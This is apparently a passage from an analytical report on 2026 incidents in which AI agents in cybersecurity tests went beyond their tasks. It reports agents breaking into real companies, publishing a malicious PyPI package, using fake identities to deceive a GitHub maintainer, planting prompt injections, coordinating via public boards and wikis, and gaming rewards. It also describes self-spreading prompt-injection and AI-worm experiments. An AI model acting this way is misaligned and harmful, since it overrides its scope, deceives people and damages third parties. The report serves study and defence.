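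OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. The company found three incidents across six runs, all in capture-the-flag tasks supplied by Irregular. Claude was told to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network, with no limits on where to look. Claude was also told in the prompt that this was a simulation without internet access.

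The last part was false. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines with a live connection, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had switched off its classifiers and usual misuse monitoring, though the models still had their safety training. The models used basic techniques to get into the three organisations and did not need any unknown flaws.

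In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious effect of the three incidents. The model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but the model did not stop. In two of them, its reasoning included the claim that the real company must be part of the exercise.

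Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering an account took considerable effort, and at one point the model tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The code sent back credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get further into the company's systems. The model did not know the company existed when it published the package.

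Early in that run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation. One reason was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

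In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task, identified the target as real, and ended the attack without anyone telling it to.

This last case makes Anthropic cautiously optimistic, because the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. The evidence for a trend is weak, since each model faced a different scenario with different clues, and the research model's good behaviour was seen in only one run, after it had already broken in. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7 and recognised the problem earlier, but it still went on to harm an organisation it had never targeted.

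Anthropic also argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is partly fair, because an agent that has been told everything is simulated, and given no limits on where to look, has some reason to treat whatever it finds as within its scope. The argument is weaker for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

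The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real company when it gets the opportunity, because the total includes runs in which the model never came across an outside system. The review also missed an incident. In September Anthropic reported on a much wider search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's reckless behaviour worried Anthropic most.

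Anthropic found no other case of similar or greater severity. A first scan picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that needed a closer look, so the finding depends on how well Claude judges other Claude models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was planning an independent review with METR.

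### Meta and Moonshot

Meta's case closely resembles Anthropic's. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed organisation. The model was taking a capture-the-flag test, and Irregular had failed to block its internet access. In a statement carried by The News, Meta said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service and that the company was still investigating. In the letter, the senator's office questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

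Meta's incident and all four of Anthropic's happened in tests from the same supplier. They may share a cause, so they are weaker evidence that test environments are commonly left open than five independent incidents would be. They also show how one supplier's mistake can affect several AI companies and, through them, organisations that have never heard of the supplier.

The case involving Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, is less clear. Frontier Security, an American company that was testing the model, said that it had bypassed its sandbox and obtained information from outside the test, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour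 or the test's configuration was to blame. If the configuration left a route open, the case belongs with Meta's and Anthropic's rather than OpenAI's. Either way, reaching GitHub is much less serious than breaking into a company.

Frontier Security's main worry was that Kimi K3 is publicly available, so anyone can run it. But an attacker does not need a model that escapes from a sandbox, because the attacker can connect the model to the internet.

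### AISI's agents and the open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 research runs in which seven models tried to solve two of the institute's cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the model developers' classifiers were off. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

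Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in a sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub.

The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent described the code as an accidental leftover and used a second identity to back up the story. The maintainer still refused to accept the code.

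The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. Another GitHub user became suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated container to see what it did. Mythos 5 briefly gained full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials, but the container held none.

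Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate, as they had at OpenAI. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. According to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories in one run.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The most serious attempts failed, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, which could then have reached everyone who installed the project's next version.

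Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two reviews measured different things. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access, and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful intrusions. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, since some agents picked up what others had left behind. The difference between the models is large enough to take seriously, but 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

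AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. The prompt in Anthropic's test included a false statement that Mythos 5 had no internet access. In its own test, AISI deliberately connected the model to the internet, so that error cannot explain the model's actions there, though the model may still have believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

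## What makes an agent go beyond its task

None of the prompts in these tests included an instruction to attack an outside organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each looked for conditions that might have led their agents to try anyway.

| Possible cause | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's first three incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible or blocked task | Many tasks | Simulated target hard or impossible to reach in five of six runs | Task seemed unsolvable in some runs |
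| No stated limits | The prompt allowed only one method | No limits on where to look | No limits on using the internet |
| False or wrong information in the prompt | None reported | "No internet access" | Wrong instructions in some runs |
| Encouragement to persist | Came from training | None reported | In the prompt |
| Rewards for cheating in training | Found | None reported | None reported |
| Messages from other agents | Tens of thousands | None reported | A few |

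A blocked task is the only condition that appears in all three columns, but some agents overstepped without one. Investigators also arrived at these explanations by looking back at runs that had gone wrong, usually with several of the conditions present together. Experiments that change one condition at a time give better evidence, but few exist.

### Impossible tasks

The strongest evidence from the incidents concerns tasks that agents could not solve. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

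An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that went unsolved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it. The agent that started the main message board spent at least seven hours on its task and asked other agents for help only after concluding that the flaw could never reveal the flag.

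Impossible tasks may be linked to use of the board partly because agents work longer on them. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to use the board. But an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent do so. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so thousands probably had a task that no model had solved, yet only about 1,200 used the board.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested the link more directly by altering coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Models from the leading developers often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more. But exploiting a faulty test is very different from breaking into another company, and these results don't show that a model would do that.

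In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI thinks this encouraged the agents to overstep, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Missing limits and false statements

AISI had not told its agents to stay off other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone. It says it had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions. After reading the prompt that AISI published, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded.

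The comparison suits AISI's prompt, although a human tester given the same instructions would hardly have taken them as permission to invent identities and deceive a stranger. It does not suit OpenAI's case because, according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told the agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail the test. One agent showed that it understood this limit when it reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

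*ScopeBench* (2026) measures how much a stated limit helps. It gives agents the same task with no scope statement, a casual one or a formal one. With either kind of statement, an agent can complete the task only by going outside the stated scope. If 20 of 100 agents given a statement succeed, at least 20 broke the rules, and possibly more, because an agent can break a rule and still fail.

A false statement in a prompt can also mislead an agent about the effects of its actions. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt's claim that there was no internet access gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fake. Anthropic suggests that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the internet connection. This is plausible, but Anthropic offers no comparison to support it. The false claim helps explain why Claude Opus 4.7 began its attack, but it is a weaker explanation for why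 the model continued after recognising that the target was real.

Agents can form false beliefs even when the prompt doesn't mislead them. OpenAI's agents, for example, misjudged how the scorer worked after reading the published description of ExploitGym, and many kept attacking Hugging Face even though they already had the correct flag. An operator can remove false statements from a prompt but cannot anticipate everything an agent will misunderstand.

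### Encouragement to persist

A comment under Schneier's post quotes AISI's system prompt as telling agents "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Operators often write such lines because agents that stop at the first error are of little use. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* examined what can happen when a security control causes the error. Irregular simulated a company whose agents did routine work such as researching documents and maintaining backups. The agents' prompts described the work as urgent or told them not to accept failure, and did not mention attacking anything.

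In one scenario, an agent reported that it could not open a restricted document. Its supervising agent kept demanding results until the first agent broke into the document system. In another, a backup agent disabled malware protection to complete a download, although Irregular describes refusal as highly likely in that scenario.

Irregular attributes the behaviour to four things: freedom to run any command, prompts that encourage initiative, obstacles such as a refused login, and agents that urge each other on. These explanations are reasonable, but Irregular does not compare these runs with runs using calmer prompts. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can follow ordinary encouragement in a prompt, but not how much the encouragement contributed.

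### Rewards for cheating in training

Persistence also comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, even if that behavior was cheating.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for going beyond their tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could test inputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted that copy as its own work. In another, a social media post had to carry a particular time, but the site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time.

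OpenAI then searched its records of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as the run went on. OpenAI says only that rewarding this behaviour "may have contributed" to the incident. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a matching model trained without those rewards.

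The problem is hard to remove because OpenAI cannot easily make all its training tasks solvable, and because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what the user wants. Organisations that buy access to a model also have no practical way to find out which shortcuts its training rewarded.

### Messages from other agents

OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. It believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone, and that training then rewarded some of their improvised communication too.

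Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents already had a motive to attack, and the board mainly gave them a way to do it.

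Some agents also used the others' behavior as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But agents could also restrain each other. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

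An agent can overstep without messages from other agents, since Anthropic reported none. Such messages probably matter most for scale, because they can let hundreds of agents act on what one agent discovers.

### An experiment with twelve factors

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve conditions independently in a study of 23 models from four developers, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the team worked at AISI, and the study came out in April, three months before the institute's own incident.

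The researchers built 11 scenarios, mostly set in offices. In one, an employee asks an email assistant to send an urgent message opposing a purchase of computer chips. In another, a system that selects important messages for a chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the system. Each scenario gives the model a chance for *unsanctioned behaviour*, which broadly means acting on its own in a way people would disapprove of. A separate model judged whether this had happened.

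The study calls the first six factors in the table strategic because they affect whether overstepping would help a model pursuing a goal. The other six are non-strategic.

| Factor | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether the model's goal or values clash with people's | Among the largest |
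| Threat to the AI | Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person seems likely to review its actions | Inconsistent, seldom large |
| Efficacy | Whether overstepping would achieve anything | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether others can supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Instruction against misbehaviour | Whether the prompt discourages acts people would disapprove of | Among the largest |
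| Independence instruction | Whether the prompt favours acting alone or consulting people | Among the largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How the prompt tells it to think about the task | Not among the largest |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Differs by developer |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning label | The name of the tag around its reasoning | Very small |

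For each run, the researchers chose the settings at random, and they collected 628,653 runs in all. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for a particular model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. The fraction p / (1 − p) is called the odds.

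Suppose an agent oversteps in 5 of 100 runs. Its odds of overstepping are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A change with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 0.105, so the agent oversteps in roughly 9.5 of 100 runs. The same ratio would raise a rate of 33% to 50%, but a rate of 96% only to 98%. Odds ratios multiply, so two such changes would take the agent from 5% to about 17%.

Three of the four strongest factors are operator instructions: the goal, the warning against misbehaviour, and the advice on whether to act alone. This is the best evidence that the wording of a system prompt matters, because each run got its wording at random. It supports the suspicion that encouraging an agent to act independently is risky and that telling it where to stop helps.

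Strategic factors accounted for about half of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, with most models between 30% and 70%. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in that share as models became more capable, but they did find some evidence that stronger models react more to goal conflict. Whether overstepping would work made little difference to the models' behavior. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were carefully calculating how to achieve their goals, but the clues about whether overstepping would work were subtle, and the models may have missed them.

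The study is much less informative about how often agents overstep. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They tested each change on randomly chosen settings and models, which makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the scenarios are still artificial. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test.

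Some of the behaviour was also mild. The recent Claude models reacted strongly to goal conflict in the email scenario, but the unsanctioned act there was failing to send the message, and they had often asked the user for clarification first, despite the deadline. That is quite different from attacking a stranger's server, and none of the scenarios tested an impossible hacking task.

### OpenAI's comparison of setups

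OpenAI ran a test much closer to the July events. It measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task, in two setups. One used a short, generic system prompt of the kind OpenAI uses for research. The other used the harness and system prompt of a commercial product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI reports that the commercial setup can reduce attempts by a factor of more than 100.

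The result shows that the same model can be far more or less likely to go beyond its task depending on the setup around it. It also suggests that the July tests overstate the risk from the product customers use.

The experiments do not show which change helped, because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together. The instruction to stay within bounds may account for nearly all of the improvement or very little of it. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and it refers to the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. Its descriptions of the experiments do not specify which model OpenAI tested. The phrase "can fall" may describe the best result rather than the average.

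A hundredfold drop would still leave some risk when so many agents are involved. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the same reduction would have left about seven. That could still have been enough to start the break-in, since a single agent found the credentials that started it. But seven agents would have achieved much less than 700, because so much of the attack depended on shared work.

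### Operational failure or misalignment

The people who ran and studied these tests disagree about what kind of failure they were. Some see an operational failure, in which testers put capable hacking models in badly built environments and got a predictable result. If so, better test environments should fix most of the problem. Others see an alignment failure because the models did things nobody wanted, despite having good evidence of this. In that case, the same models could behave this way for a customer.

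Anthropic favours the operational explanation for its own incidents and saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Willison (2026) takes a similar view of AISI's case. He was surprised that AISI had given agents open internet access with the developers' classifiers turned off, but found the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising".

OpenAI, by contrast, calls its agents' actions misaligned, even though the operational reading would have reflected better on its models. It identifies four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what happened, but considers the deception new and more severe than it had expected.

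An open connection explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why it attacked after recognising that the company was real or that the attack was outside its task. The alignment reading is therefore strongest for OpenAI's agents and Opus 4.7, and weakest for an agent that still believed the false statement in its prompt. Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI falls between these cases, because nobody knows how far it understood that the maintainer was a real person.

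OpenAI's agents put passing a test ahead of limits they had understood. An agent can be misaligned in this sense without having a goal of its own. This is hardly reassuring for operators, since every agent has some task to complete. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research says of such cases, "This is going to happen more and more."

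### Could someone provoke this deliberately?

Someone who wanted an agent to cause trouble might not have to ask for anything harmful. Difficult work, loose instructions and pressure to succeed could be enough, and these are common in ordinary use. A misuse classifier that looks for dangerous requests would therefore have little to detect at the start, though it might still block the agent's later actions.

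Relying on an agent to overstep its task would be a poor way to attack a particular victim. In AISI's test, 112 of 122 runs stayed within bounds even with open internet access and no classifiers. The agents that did overstep chose their own targets, sometimes by mistake. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project apparently because it mistook the project for part of the challenge. A criminal with a victim in mind would do better to direct the attack, as the criminals in Anthropic's reports did.

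The method might appeal more to someone who did not care who got hurt, or who wanted to pass the damage off as an accident. Investigators could struggle to tell that person from a careless operator. An expert interviewed by Scientific American argues that people must answer for what their agents do because people create the agents and set their tasks. Under that rule, an operator could not escape responsibility just by leaving the harmful step out of the prompt.

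An outsider might also exploit pressure that the operator has already put on the agent. In Irregular's backup scenario, someone who had got into the company's chat system made a short, ordinary request for a download that was actually malware. The agent overrode the protection because the company's own system prompt insisted that downloads succeed. Operators can remove this pressure by deleting such lines.

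### Clear scope, solvable tasks and permission to stop

The easiest remedy is to state the task's scope explicitly, so that the agent doesn't have to guess it. Instead of just asking the agent to "free some space", the online shop's employee could allow it to delete temporary files and logs older than a month on one server, put the backups and the customer database off limits, and tell it to report back if this does not free enough space.

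Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. The randomised study and OpenAI's comparison suggest that such wording can help, though neither tested a scope statement alone. It will not stop every agent. OpenAI's agents understood their limits and attacked anyway, and the agent at PocketOS took destructive action despite written rules against it.

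Testers can also check that a task has a solution, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. This is harder outside a test. The shop's employee asked the agent partly because they do not know whether the server has enough disposable files. A user in that position can instead tell the agent that "this cannot be done safely" is an acceptable answer.

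Models also need training to give that answer. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions when they find new tools or exposed credentials during long tasks.

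Early signs suggest that models are improving. In OpenAI's later test of difficult and impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, although GPT-5.6 Sol often had. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so it is unclear how much this training contributed.

The training could also go too far. A model rewarded for declaring tasks impossible might learn to give up on hard ones, and a model that asks about everything saves its user little work. At present, the more common problem seems to be agents that ask too little. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegating work to agents, counted 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. The real gap could be smaller, because users may be less likely to report a needless question than a serious mistake.

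Stopping is not always safe. An agent moving a hospital's records at night may leave them unusable if it pauses halfway to ask a question and nobody answers until morning. The operator has to decide beforehand who will answer questions and what state the agent should leave the system in while it waits.

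## How damage grows and reaches critical services

An agent that works on a hospital's records overnight can make thousands of changes before anyone comes in. The harm depends on how fast the agent acts, how soon somebody stops it, and what else relies on the systems it changes.

### Counting the changes before a stop

The simplest estimate is a multiplication:

changes before the stop = rate of action × time to stop

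Suppose the agent makes one wrong change every two seconds, and hospital staff take 30 minutes to notice and shut it down. By then it has made 900 changes. If 2% of them are irreversible, the hospital is left with 18 changes it can't undo. A control that blocks 95% of irreversible changes would reduce that to 0.9 on average.

Each of the 900 changes has a 0.1% chance of being irreversible and getting past the control (0.02 × 0.05). Although that gives an average of only 0.9 such changes, the chance that the hospital suffers at least one is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%, if the changes are independent. Staff also have to undo the 882 reversible changes, which would take more than 73 hours at five minutes each.

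| Situation | Changes | Irreversible (2%) | Expected to get past the control | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, stopped after 5 minutes | 150 | 3 | 0.15 | 14% |
| One agent, stopped after 30 minutes | 900 | 18 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Ten agents, stopped after 30 minutes | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | Over 99% |
| One agent, unattended for 8 hours | 14,400 | 288 | 14.4 | Over 99% |

These rates and percentages are assumptions, and real rates vary widely. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days in the Hugging Face break-in. Counting actions of every kind, that averages one every 22 seconds across hundreds of agents combined.

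The model also assumes that the agent works at a steady rate, that every irreversible change is equally bad, and that the stop takes full effect at once. These assumptions can fail badly, as at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the live database with one request and even a very fast response would have come too late. Mistakes also tend to come in groups. An agent that wrongly decides a folder is disposable may delete everything in it, so most nights could pass without a loss and one night could bring hundreds. The average might still be 0.9, but the 59% figure would be wrong. A blocked agent may also try another way to do the same thing, so a control that stops 95% of first attempts may stop a smaller share overall.

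### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software can get out of control without any AI. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

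1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.
3. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server. A change in 2005 had accidentally disabled its count of completed shares, so the server kept sending orders after the market had filled the customers' requests.
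4. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code was on those servers too, and it started sending orders from them as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. This also harmed other investors, who bought and sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

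Knight had several chances to limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the program sending the orders, so the orders continued after the account exceeded it. Knight also had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and the program kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

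An AI agent would probably act far more slowly than Knight's servers, but it could be harder to stop. Knight's program repeated one simple operation and could not have looked for another connection to the market after losing the first, as an agent might. Step 4 also shows that the multiplication is incomplete, because it counts the response only as the end of the damage, and Knight's response made the damage worse.

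### How one failure causes others

In a *cascading failure*, one system fails and brings down others that rely on it, and these may bring down more. Its size depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If the average is 0.5, the expected total, including the first, is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. At 0.9, it is 10. At 1 or above, the formula no longer works, and the failure can keep spreading until no connected systems are left or someone cuts the connections. A modest increase in how much systems depend on each other can therefore cause many more of them to fail.

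Shared credentials are one such dependence. If a hosting company uses the same administrator password for 200 customers, an agent that finds it on the online shop's server can reach the other 199. An agent can also use one credential to find others, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Large organisations use central management systems to install software or change settings on thousands of computers at once, so an agent with access to such a system can make the same mistake on all of them in a single action. In the multiplication above, this would count as one change. Staff may also need the same system to reverse the mistake, and if the agent has damaged that system, they may have to repair the computers one by one.

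Organisations that have no contact with each other can still fail together because they use the same supplier or software. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2017 involving worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. These worms did not use AI, and they exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

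Using a second supplier does not always protect a service. For example, a hospital that keeps its backups with another supplier gains little if both suppliers rent their servers from the same cloud provider, and the hospital may not know that they do.

### Prompts that copy themselves in the laboratory

Agents that exchange messages can also pass on instructions. A self-spreading prompt is a prompt injection that makes the agent reading it carry out a task and send the injection to other agents. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an early demonstration called Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988.

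Later experiments have used more realistic agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, on an isolated test network. A trial counted as successful only if the agent saved the planted instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. In a separate test that allowed up to five steps from agent to agent, the average chain lasted 3.0 to 4.8 steps, depending on how the instruction travelled. Chains were shortest when agents had to write the instruction out again themselves, because the wording became vaguer with each copy. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the real deployments the team examined had the necessary controls switched on.

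The study also projects how an infection would spread among OpenClaw's roughly 40,000 active copies. If each infected agent meets five others per round and infects 84% of them, it causes 4.2 new infections, far above the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. Even with Kimi K2.5, the projection ends with about 95% of agents infected if operators clean up 5% of infections per round. But it assumes that all the agents run the same model and that each one meets five others per round. A real network would mix models and owners, which would probably slow the spread.

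In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite self-spreading messages over many generations and keep the versions that spread best. One of the resulting messages spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, getting them to delete files from a user's home folder and pass the instruction on. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to messages of this kind, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

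Agents with work to do spread the messages less, often because they got distracted and forgot. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. When the researchers built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce a message that spread successfully there, partly because other posts diluted the messages.

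The warning is easy to add and worth including, but it is only text in a prompt, and a more determined attacker might get past it. A sandbox restricts what the agent can do whether or not the model follows the warning.

OpenAI's models have shown the same weakness in simulation. On 27 June 2026, GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, found a prompt injection that copies itself, which OpenAI published on 25 September. In one example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. Cross notes that the published examples show only one agent reproducing the attack text, not the text spreading through a chain of agents, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations.

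Guan and colleagues tested a worm that needs no prompt injection because an AI agent hacks into each new machine. The agent runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, and it can use the processors of the machines it takes over, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account. Over seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. One patch protected against the flaw used in the 2017 attacks, but this agent looks for a different weakness on each machine. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

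The worm spread slowly, however, infecting roughly one new machine every eight hours. The researchers had also seeded the network with common weaknesses, so a well-maintained network would probably resist it better. They left out features that would help the worm avoid detection, but a criminal would want to add them.

### What has happened between real agents

The evidence from real networks is much weaker. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no sign that any had been very successful.

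Real agents have passed instructions to one another through a wiki as well as the message board used in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a small German wiki for programmers, according to a Reuters investigation retold in *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The agents exchanged advice there on cheating at their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. In June the site's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed and left a note directing others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", which would be among the last deleted.

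Nothing in the account suggests that the text made its readers copy it, as a self-spreading prompt does in the laboratory. The harm also seems to have been limited to the wiki and the people who had to clean it up. But the agents needed only a public page that all of them could edit, not a direct connection to each other. An operator who blocks private messages between agents may therefore leave them with plenty of other ways to communicate.

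### How operational technology differs from office systems

Electricity, water and manufacturing also depend on operational technology, which includes the computers that control pumps and breakers. An agent that reaches these computers faces restraints that office systems don't have, but some other differences from office systems help it.

The age of industrial equipment can help or hinder an agent. A controller may stay in service for decades, and engineers often postpone updates because installing one means stopping the plant. Many older controllers accept commands from any computer that can reach them, without requiring a credential. But old equipment is often poorly documented and behaves unexpectedly, which makes it harder to control, though not necessarily harder to break, as Forescout found when Claude permanently disabled a controller. An agent cannot reach a valve that has a handwheel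 and no network connection.

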